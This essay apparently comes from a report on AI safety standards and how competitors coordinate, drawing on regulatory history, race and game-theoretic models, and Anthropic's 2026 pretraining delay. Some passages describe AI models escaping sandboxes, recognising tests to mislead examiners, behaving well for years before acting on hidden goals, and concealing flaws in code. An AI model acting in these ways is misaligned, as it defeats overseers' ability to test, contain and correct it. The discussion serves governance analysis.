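The NIH required weakened bacteria before it had approved a strain, but it had good reason to expect a suitable one within months. Biologists had begun developing such bacteria around the time of Asilomar. In December 1975, specialists at a workshop in La Jolla agreed that suitable organisms would be available in the near future, with laboratory tests to prove it. The NIH's advisory committee met in the same town immediately afterwards to settle its proposed guidelines. Roy Curtiss, a member of that committee, had designed a strain of *E. coli* called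 χ1776 that needed nutrients from the laboratory and could not tolerate bile. The NIH certified it after releasing the guidelines.

The condition still changed what scientists did. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat gene for insulin and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The NIH could withdraw its grants from scientists who broke its rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies that funded the research adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to follow them.

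As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH relaxed its requirements. It revised the rules for the most common laboratory strain in January 1979 and later exempted most experiments that used that strain. A rule that permits work under stated conditions is easier to loosen than a ban, because the regulator has already said what would satisfy it.

A government could apply a similar rule to AI developers, letting them train models above a certain capability level only inside a computing environment that outside experts had tested and certified. Developers who wanted to train such models would then have a strong reason to pay for better containment, much as geneticists had a reason to want weaker bacteria.

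Unlike bacteria, an AI model may look for a way out of containment. A test of whether *E. coli* survives in river water will have the same result next year, but a more capable model may find a flaw in its sandbox that the testers missed. Certifiers would therefore need to repeat their work with each generation of models. They would also need legal authority, because frontier developers pay for their own research and can't be threatened with the loss of a grant.

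### When experts cannot agree on a test

The reader who told Karnofsky in 2023 that nobody knew how to verify a powerful AI system also asked whether any industry had written safety standards while people were confused about what safety would require. Another participant had worked on medical robots, where companies usually waited for the first product to reach the market and then copied its approach. Medical standards barely covered machine learning, so companies had to invent their own arguments and persuade the US Food and Drug Administration. Many decided not to risk it and instead kept a surgeon in control of the robot or used older kinds of software.

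Karnofsky's call for studies of standards in other industries produced several dozen. He found them helpful and hoped to write up his reflections, but *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* contains only a list of links. The question of whether standards bodies can mandate AI safety practices that are still undeveloped therefore has no systematic answer yet.

Holtman thought that disagreement among experts was less of an obstacle than the reader feared, because "deciding not to agree is always an option". If a committee did not agree, the standard would leave the system no way to comply. He considered the most alarming systems the easiest to deal with, because a committee would soon agree that it had no method for showing that a wildly unpredictable system was safe.

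A gap in European rail standards had the effect that Holtman predicted. Haxthausen and colleagues found that the standards gave no guidance on checking AI functions that use machine learning, and forbade AI components in all but the least critical safety work. A fully autonomous train for ordinary lines therefore could not be certified. At the time of their paper, the French railways were testing their trains under a driver's supervision at no more than 25 km/h.

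Trains and medical devices, however, usually need approval before anyone can use them, and approval requires proof that they are safe. The AI Act works differently for many of the systems it covers. Holtman, writing before the Act was final, expected its other routes to market to involve expert scrutiny too. This is true of biometric systems, which outside assessors check, but less true of hiring tools, whose developers can usually check their own compliance and may not hear from the authorities until later.

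The committee may also produce no standard at all, and EU legislators responded to that in 2026 by postponing the duties. So an unsolved safety problem keeps a system off the market only if the law already forbids release without proof and politicians are willing to keep that rule. When experts disagree, such a law protects the public but delays some products that would have been safe, while a law that permits release by default benefits the developer.

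### Telling whether a result has been reached

Congress could demand cleaner exhaust because engineers could measure what was in it. Ford and Engelhard disagreed about the fuel and the driving cycle, but they agreed on what a gram of carbon monoxide was, so another test could settle the argument.

American courts have treated repeatable test results as a condition for forcing technology. Around 1970 the Department of Transportation wanted cars to protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, which in practice meant airbags. No manufacturer was mass-producing them, and several sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could demand technology that did not yet exist. But it blocked the rule because the department had described its crash-test dummy so loosely that two dummies could meet the description and give different results in the same car.

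A performance test is harder to set for alignment than for airbags, where everyone at least agreed that the dummy should come out of the crash undamaged. When an AI model fails a test, it isn't always clear what kind of failure the tester has found. Coglianese and Crum compare models to dogs. One dog bites because its owner trained it to, another because its owner trained it badly, and a third because it ignores its owner. A harmful answer from a model could reflect the developer's own bad aims, a mistake in training, or a goal that the model pursues against the developer's wishes. A test that counts harmful answers would score all three the same, even though only the last two are failures of alignment.

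Cheating is another problem. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to the cars and driving them. An AI model that recognises tests could similarly mislead its examiners, even if no engineer planned it.

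Watching the model in real use would help less than it did with Volkswagen, because a diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, while a model with a goal of its own might act on it only on the rare occasion when it was likely to succeed, after years of good behaviour. Overseers would also have to recognise the act as wrong. If the model hid a flaw in code they could not fully follow, they might miss it even with a perfect record of what the model did.

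When an outcome is hard to measure directly, rule-makers can sometimes measure a substitute. Coglianese and Lazer mention carbon dioxide, which a regulator can estimate from the fuel a company burns instead of measuring it at every chimney. A substitute for alignment might be a pattern in a model's internal calculations that appears whenever it is deceiving someone. To trust the pattern, researchers would have to check it against cases where they already knew whether the model was being deceptive. They could create such cases by training models to deceive, but a pattern found in those models might be absent in one that had learned to deceive on its own.

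Management-based rules need less measurement, but they still need some. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies are unlikely to carry out costly plans in the public interest unless the rule-maker can make sure they take them seriously. An inspector at a meat plant can have a sample tested to find out whether the plan is working. An inspector at an AI company could check that staff had run every test they promised, that the sandbox had contained the model and that the off switch worked. If the company also claimed in its plan that the model shared its developer's goals, the inspector would have to take the company's word for it or refuse to approve the model until somebody found a way to check.

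## Standards as a way for competitors to coordinate

Competitors, like inspectors, may have to take an AI company's word that its model is safe. Suppose a chief executive would spend six months on safety work if every rival did the same, but she can't see what they are doing. If she waits and they don't, a less careful company releases its system first, and her delay protects nobody. Her rivals reason the same way, so they all hurry, although each would prefer that they all took care.

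Defenders of standards think a shared standard could change this even before the technical problems are solved. It could give each company reason to expect the others to be careful, or make carelessness expensive. Many people in the industry recognise the problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

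### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

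A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *h* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *h* is the hostility between teams. At *h* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *h* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *hs*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

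*hs*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*hn*).

If µ is at least as large as *hn*, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with µ because, when µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1, so that the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams matters as much as the gap between total safety and none.

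| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *h* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *h* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *h* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The surprising result is that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind.

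Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility between competing teams by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They think that with enough coordination, the teams could also agree to take more care than competition would otherwise allow. A safety standard would be one such agreement.

However, the model assumes that a team choosing total safety always achieves it. Its developers already know how to build a safe system, and only competition stops them. Critics of AI safety standards say that developers lack this knowledge for alignment, so the model can't settle the dispute with them.

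### Cihon's argument

In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) use externalities, the effects of a decision on people outside it, to distinguish two problems that standards address. When a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, users mainly need to settle on the same choice. Pollution is harder to address because it creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by polluting, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

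Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical and technological effects from those that arise from government policy. If one country relaxed its AI rules to attract companies, for example, its neighbours might feel pressure to do the same. Cihon feared such a race between countries as well as the one between companies.

Cihon renamed the two categories in Abbott and Snidal's first distinction. Firms follow "network standards" because each gains when others use them too, while "enforced standards" protect outsiders and firms are tempted to ignore them. He combined this distinction with a second one, between standards for products and standards for how an organisation works.

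| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi connections; dimensions of shipping containers | ISO 9001 for quality management; ISO/IEC 27001 for information security |
| Enforced | Certified paper from sustainable forests; the CE mark for goods sold in Europe | ISO 14001 for environmental management; ISO 26262 for the functional safety of road vehicles |

Someone has to write a network standard such as Wi-Fi, but it needs little policing because a company that departs from it mostly hurts itself. An enforced standard also needs an institution to check compliance and reward or punish companies. That institution could be a regulator, a customer with a contract or an outside auditor who issues certificates.

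Most international standards from ISO, IEC and IEEE are network standards for products. A safety standard for AI research would be an enforced process standard, so these bodies' experience is of limited help. Cihon adds that such standards become harder to establish the further they are from an ordinary sale. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can ask for a certificate, but an experiment in which a model first shows a dangerous ability has no buyer to ask for one. Cihon found no precedent for standards on fundamental research and thought a safety standard for it was unlikely without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

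He still thought the effort worthwhile, partly because standards could build trust between rivals. A standards body gives opponents somewhere to work out their differences, and a modest agreement about definitions or measurements can lead to a stronger one. The 1985 Vienna Convention, for instance, set up a framework for protecting the ozone layer without requiring countries to cut production of the chemicals that damage it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty built on that framework, required those cuts.

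Trust also depends on what rivals know about each other. Complete openness could be dangerous, because publishing a powerful model would make it available to everyone, and even reporting what a model can do might cause harm. Cihon therefore wanted partial openness. A laboratory that publicly commits to a particular standard tells its rivals something about its precautions without revealing its technology.

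The race model gives some support to this idea, since knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in that model, and a safety standard could reveal precautions instead. But Cihon's proposed common measure of AI capabilities would supply the information that raises the risk. This worry matters less in 2026 than in 2013, because developers now announce benchmark scores with every release and rivals already have a fair idea of who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can hinder trust.

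Cihon's last main argument is that standards can shape the culture of research. Researchers learn from a standard what others expect of them, and a laboratory that adopts an international one acknowledges that outsiders have a stake in its work. Researchers who repeat a safety procedure may come to treat it as routine, and software with the procedure built in reminds whoever uses it. Cihon offers this mostly as theory. But people can also get used to ticking boxes without following the procedure, as many surgical teams in Ontario may have done with their checklist.

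Standards might even speed up the race. If a company can sell the same system in fifty countries, it earns more money to spend on research. Cihon acknowledged this concern and hoped that safety standards and greater trust would offset the effect.

### When care is worthwhile

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how much depends on whether the safety practice works. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are fast, each gets 2. If only one is fast, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both are careful, each gets 2 + 2*e*, where *e* ranges from 0 for a useless safety practice to 1 for one that works perfectly.

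| Payoff to the developer | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 2 + 2*e* | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the chance, in the developer's opinion, that the rival will be careful. Being careful then pays *q*(2 + 2*e*) on average, and being fast pays 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 2 + *q*. Care is the better choice when

*q*(2 + 2*e*) > 2 + *q*, that is, when *q* > 2/(1 + 2*e*).

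With a perfect practice (*e* = 1), a developer will be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to be careful. If a public standard raised both developers' confidence from 60% to 70%, both would switch from fast to careful and each would get 4 instead of 2, without anyone paying a fine or inventing anything. In this case, Cihon is right that trust between rivals can make AI safer.

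When the practice is less effective, the developer needs more confidence that its rival will take care. At *e* = 0.75 it needs 80% confidence. At *e* = 0.5 the formula requires *q* > 1, which is impossible. No belief about the rival is enough, because even a developer certain of the rival's care would get 3 either way.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *e* is below 0.5. Suppose *e* = 0.25. The developers would each get 2.5 if both were careful and 2 if both were fast, so both would gain from an agreement to be careful. But each does better by going fast whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the other is careful and 2 instead of 0 if the other is fast. A promise is therefore not enough, and the agreement needs a penalty for breaking it.

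If a developer who goes fast expects to lose an amount *p*, care is the better choice when

*p* > 2 − *q*(1 + 2*e*).

At *e* = 0.25, a developer that is sure its rival will be careful needs to face a penalty above 0.5. The penalty must be above 1.25 if the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or fast, and above 2 if it is sure the rival will be fast. The penalty can therefore be smaller when a developer trusts its rival more. These figures are average losses, so if inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine must be four times as large.

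| How well the practice works (*e*) | Payoff to each if both are careful | Confidence needed without a penalty | Penalty needed if each is certain of the other's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Above 67% | None |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | Above 80% | None |
| 0.5 | 3 | No belief suffices | Anything above 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | No belief suffices | Above 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | No belief suffices | Above 1 |

Real developers compete again with each new generation of models, and this can partly replace a fine. Suppose each developer stays careful until the other cheats, then goes fast in every later round. At *e* = 0.25, a developer that cheats gets 3 once and 2 in every later round, while one that stays careful gets 2.5 every round. Staying careful is at least as good if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 2*e*, or 50% here. This works only if each developer notices when the other cheats. It also stops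 working near the end of a race, when a company believes its next model will decide the outcome.

The game includes only the two developers, but their neighbours and customers would also benefit from a practice that worked. A government might therefore reasonably impose a larger penalty than the companies would agree to between themselves. If the practice is useless, though, a penalty would make both companies follow it without making anyone safer, because trust and fines can change only how many developers follow a practice and not how well it works.

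### What rivals could agree on now

The rivals in the game could agree on a practice that is more modest than an alignment method and already works reasonably well.

They could start with disclosure. If each company had to publish which safety tests it ran and which protections it used, its rivals could better judge whether it was being careful. Disclosure prevents few accidents by itself, and a company could lie. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that all frontier companies admit outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, who could verify that safety measures operate as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry.

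If a model escapes from one company's sandbox, every other company would benefit from an incident report explaining how. But reporting the escape would embarrass the company and help its rivals, so each company has a reason to keep quiet. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time. A standard for AI incidents could include similar protection, or a law could require the reports.

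If competitors agreed to test models before release, none of them could gain a few weeks by skipping the tests. The agreement would do more to prevent misuse than to catch a misaligned model, which may recognise the tests and behave well during them.

The most ambitious option is for all developers to agree on a condition under which they will stop. This needs no method of alignment because it only postpones the danger, but it does require measuring capabilities and checking that everybody has stopped. Amodei wants rules that block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

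Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time such a waiting period would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

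These numbers come from a model of events that haven't happened, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, but they are still far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. A stopping point is useful only if it lasts long enough for researchers to learn something that makes the next step safer. In the game, a pause too short for that would have a low *e*, even if every company observed it.

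### What ISO 14001 achieved

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 is Cihon's best example of companies paying to follow an enforced standard. By 2017 companies held more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000 and involved regular, intensive audits, but it improved the company's reputation with environmental regulators. A reward for being careful affects a company's choice in the same way as an equal penalty for being fast, so ISO 14001 works roughly as an enforced standard should in the game.

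ISO 14001 spread good practice to middling companies that didn't market themselves as green. Cihon nevertheless thinks its success was narrow and that it "has not solved larger environmental challenges". This is his judgement rather than a measurement, as the number of certificates shows how many sites adopted a management system, not how much less they polluted. The standard requires a company to set environmental objectives and work towards them but doesn't limit emissions, so a certified factory may still pollute heavily.

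Other examples of success were hard to find. When Cihon summarised his report in *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a reader asked for cases where international technical standards had prevented a lot of harm relative to their cost. Another commenter suggested energy efficiency standards, which sometimes begin in one country and spread abroad.

ISO 14001 suggests that companies will accept moderate costs to meet a standard, but a safety standard would require more of AI developers in a race. Factory managers already knew many ways to reduce waste, whereas nobody has an adequate method of alignment. A factory that spends $100,000 on certification also doesn't expect a competitor to take the entire market in the meantime. AI developers may fear losing nearly all of theirs if they give up a lead, and a certificate is a small reward for taking that risk.

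### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic showed that a leading developer would give up some time without an agreement. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

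Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic may lose six weeks on one training run, which could matter a lot to its sales, while its other research continues and its rivals keep working.

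METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even with a six-week pause in one stage of its work, the company may still be progressing faster than it was in 2025.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. It does suggest that a developer can announce a short delay without its share price immediately falling.

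It is harder to tell how careful the company was being. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. A third expected Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence was only months away, because cheating earlier would lose trust for little gain. That exception reflects the weakness of repeated games, where promises are least reliable in the last round.

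Anthropic itself had said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company really wanted to slow down. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed some earlier slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

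A standard could provide some of that predictability. Anthropic decided for itself when to stop, what to improve and when it would have improved enough. If a standard set those conditions in advance, rivals would know what each company was promising, and an evaluator could check whether it kept its promise. Much of such a standard would need no new science. The condition for starting again is harder to write, because "a higher standard of alignment" means little until people agree on how to measure it.

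Amodei also relies on a less formal kind of coordination, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies have a reason to be careful even without a standards body or fines, because it helps them attract staff, but this applies only to practices that recruits can see and understand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race towards superintelligence, and thinks its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If so, rivals who copied them would be coordinating on practices with a low *e*.

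### Developers who stay outside

A standard cannot coordinate people who refuse to follow it. In the 2019 United Nations University article *AI & Global Governance*, Cihon conceded that "absent enforcement, malicious actors could simply disregard" a standard's provisions. Some critics also argue that a standard would slow responsible developers and let a reckless one win.

In the illustrative game, coordinating on care becomes harder with more players. Suppose the practice works perfectly, but a single fast rival leaves a careful developer with nothing. The developer will then be careful only if it is more than 2/3 confident that all its rivals will be. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others, the chance that three rivals are all careful is 73%, so it will be careful too. Adding a fourth rival that is just as likely to be careful lowers the chance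 to 66%, so the developer will go fast.

Defenders can answer that most outsiders are too far behind to win. In the race model, when everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *h*, up to a maximum of 1. A group of companies ahead of everyone else could likewise give up part of its lead to improve safety. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so American companies would have some time to use this way, but not much.

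Outsiders may also have reasons to join. A company that must follow a standard to sell in one large market may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, and then want its competitors to face the same costs. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after American regulation restricted its own business. Trade rules are less useful because they cover products and closely related processes, and Cihon thinks they could not spread a standard for fundamental research. None of these pressures would affect a secret project with nothing to sell.

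China is the outsider that Americans mention most, but it already takes part in the standards bodies. In 2018 both countries wanted to lead SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. According to an article from United Nations University, they settled on an American secretariat, a chair who was an American employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing. This shows that the two governments can share a committee, though agreeing on vocabulary is far easier than agreeing to hold back a model.

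Some practices are worth adopting even if outsiders ignore them. Companies that exchange incident reports learn from one another whether or not a rival abroad takes part, and better protection of a model's weights makes it harder for an outsider to catch up by stealing them. Outsiders' refusal to take part is a much stronger objection to a long pause, because they can use that time to catch up.

How much this matters depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland replies that very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project would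 therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

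## What can go wrong when a standard comes too early

A standard that gets every competitor to follow the same practice will spread a bad practice as efficiently as a good one. Some critics therefore think a standard written before the solutions exist would do harm, not just fail to help with alignment. They say it might lock in a poor method, reassure people who ought to worry, slow the most careful developers, or let large companies write rules that suit them.

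### Fixing a poor method in place

In the 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data. ISO started work on the problem in 1977 with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a planned family of network protocols in seven layers. The layers ranged from the electrical signal at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. ISO published the overall model in 1984 and was still writing many of the protocols years later.

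Researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed TCP/IP, a rival to the OSI networking standards, and on 1 January 1983 they switched the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, over to it. Governments backed OSI anyway. A European decision of 1986 required public buyers to refer to European and international standards when they ordered information technology. The US government published an OSI purchasing profile in 1988 and made it compulsory for federal agencies from August 1990. Many agencies bought equipment that could run OSI and then ran TCP/IP on it. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

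TCP/IP came free with a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and its specifications were also free to read. OSI's committees had settled some disagreements by including rival options, so two products could both follow the standards and still fail to communicate. A commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' 2022 post cited the contest between the two, known as the Protocol Wars, as a warning against hastily standardising a technology that would lose.

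OSI is weak evidence of lock-in, though, because nobody got locked in. Governments and manufacturers wasted a lot of money, but engineers had an alternative and could see that it worked. Some of the effort even proved useful, and browsers still check the identity of websites with X.509, a certificate format that came out of the work on OSI's directory service.

TCP/IP shows how an early standard can become locked in. Its designers allowed for about 4.3 billion addresses, which seemed plenty for what they regarded as an experiment. In 1995, engineers published a replacement with far more addresses, but three decades later about half of Google's users were still connecting with the original version. No government had to impose the original design for it to persist. So many people depended on it that replacing it became slow and expensive.

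Organisations can also keep following official advice after the evidence no longer supports it. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted guidance that encouraged organisations to make people mix capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords and change them regularly. He had very little data on how people choose passwords. Employers built the rules into their software, and users made predictable changes, such as replacing a final 1 with a 2. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but some employers still enforce the old rules.

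A committee can avoid much of this by leaving the method open, as UL 4600 does for driverless cars. But such a standard can still lock in a poor test. If a committee adopted an alignment test that capable models can recognise as a test, developers whose models passed would have less reason to pay for a better one, and they might oppose one that their models would fail.

### False assurance

IEEE published the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. It included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was supposed to make a wireless network about as private as a wired one.

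| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | IEEE publishes the first Wi-Fi standard, including WEP |
| 2001 | Researchers publish serious flaws in WEP and demonstrate a practical attack |
| 2003 | An industry group, the Wi-Fi Alliance, begins certifying products with an interim replacement |
| 2004 | IEEE approves a full replacement and declares WEP obsolete |
| 2005 | Intruders start stealing data from TJX, an American retailer that still uses WEP in its shops |
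| 2007 | TJX discloses the theft, which involved more than 45 million payment cards |
| 2010 | The payment card industry's security rules ban WEP completely |

Much of the damage came after 2001. Shops kept using WEP because their equipment still worked and replacing it cost money, and managers who saw that encryption was on could easily assume their data was protected.

It is less clear that WEP came too early. Cryptographers in 1997 knew most of what they needed to avoid its flaws, but few of them reviewed the design, and American export rules had discouraged strong keys. Waiting would have helped only if IEEE had used the time to invite attacks on the design, as NIST later did in its post-quantum programme. A shared standard also made the repair easier, because researchers had one design to examine and the interim replacement could run on much of the existing equipment after a software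 update.

A certificate can also mislead people about what the certifier checked. The German company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had committed fraud, which no standard can rule out, but hundreds of thousands of women had received implants carrying the CE mark required for sale in Europe.

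In Europe, AI standards for quality management are appearing before standards for accuracy, which creates a milder version of this risk. A customer who hears that a hiring tool's developer follows a European AI standard may assume the standard specifies how accurate the tool must be.

A little arithmetic indicates when false assurance outweighs the good a standard does. Suppose a standard removes a fraction *a* of the risk each time somebody uses a system, but the certificate makes people use the system *k* times as much for dangerous work. Total harm is then *k*(1 − *a*) times what it was, so the standard increases harm when

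*k* > 1/(1 − *a*).

The weaker a safety practice is, the less misplaced trust it takes to cancel its effect. If the standard removes 80% of the risk, people would have to use the system more than five times as much before it did net harm. If it removes only 20%, an increase of just over a quarter is enough. The true values for AI are unknown, and the extra use may also bring benefits.

The European Commission checks harmonised standards for weaknesses. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it judges these standards partly on whether their tests are reproducible and let companies show compliance objectively. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the same criteria to all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

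Checking that results are reproducible should catch vague requirements, but it might not catch a bad alignment test. A model that recognises the test will pass it every time, whether or not it is aligned.

### The burden on careful developers

The most sceptical commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' post feared that standards would help a reckless developer win the AI race. This assumes that following the standards would significantly burden careful developers and that reckless ones could ignore them.

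If a standard describes what careful developers already do, they pay mainly for paperwork and audits, but if it requires something useless, they pay for that too. The money may matter less than the time that the few people who understand alignment would spend on committee drafts instead of research. Cihon agreed that this time was valuable and suggested that AI companies, like other large firms, employ specialists to follow the committees. These specialists could bring a researcher to a single meeting or collect comments on a draft.

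Another participant, who admitted to a bias from working in the field, replied to the sceptic that they were less worried about careless developers. They said the leading developers would probably have large resources and attract public scrutiny, so they would want to be seen leading on standards too. They pointed to encryption, where WhatsApp and several other messaging services use the Signal protocol, and so many companies rely on the common standards that somebody usually fixes a weakness quickly. WEP only partly supports this argument, because IEEE had a full replacement three years after the attacks, but TJX was still exposed a year later.

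American toy safety law shows how the burden can fall on the wrong companies. In 2007 Mattel recalled huge numbers of toys, many because of lead paint. The next year Congress made a voluntary toy standard mandatory and required independent testing of children's products. Small workshops that had never used lead paint had to spread the cost of testing over a few dozen sales. In 2009 the regulator allowed Mattel to test its toys in its own laboratories, with safeguards for their independence. Congress eased the rules for small manufacturers in 2011.

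A standard for frontier AI could avoid this by applying only to the most capable models. The developers who could do the most damage are also among the richest, so exempting small companies would reduce safety only slightly at present. That would change if training a dangerous model became cheap.

Careless developers can ignore a standard only if nobody enforces it. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest against a voluntary standard that requires expensive precautions and weakest against a modest one that a government enforces on everyone.

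### Rules that suit the incumbents

Large companies can shape a standard from inside the committee, as one did with the American boiler code. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel won a customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's version had a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about such delays. The chairman then prepared the society's answer, which implied that the delays were dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

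This kind of bias is easier to hide in a young field. If engineers had agreed on how to test a time delay, anybody could have checked the chairman's answer. Alignment has few agreed tests, and much of the relevant knowledge belongs to the companies that a standard would cover.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about the committee writing the AI Act's standards. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It also wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

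The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each person. The committee's rules restrict sharing working documents outside the organisations involved. When participants use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes, they may not identify the other participants or their employers.

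The Commission cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates. But we can't tell from these numbers who writes the text, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients.

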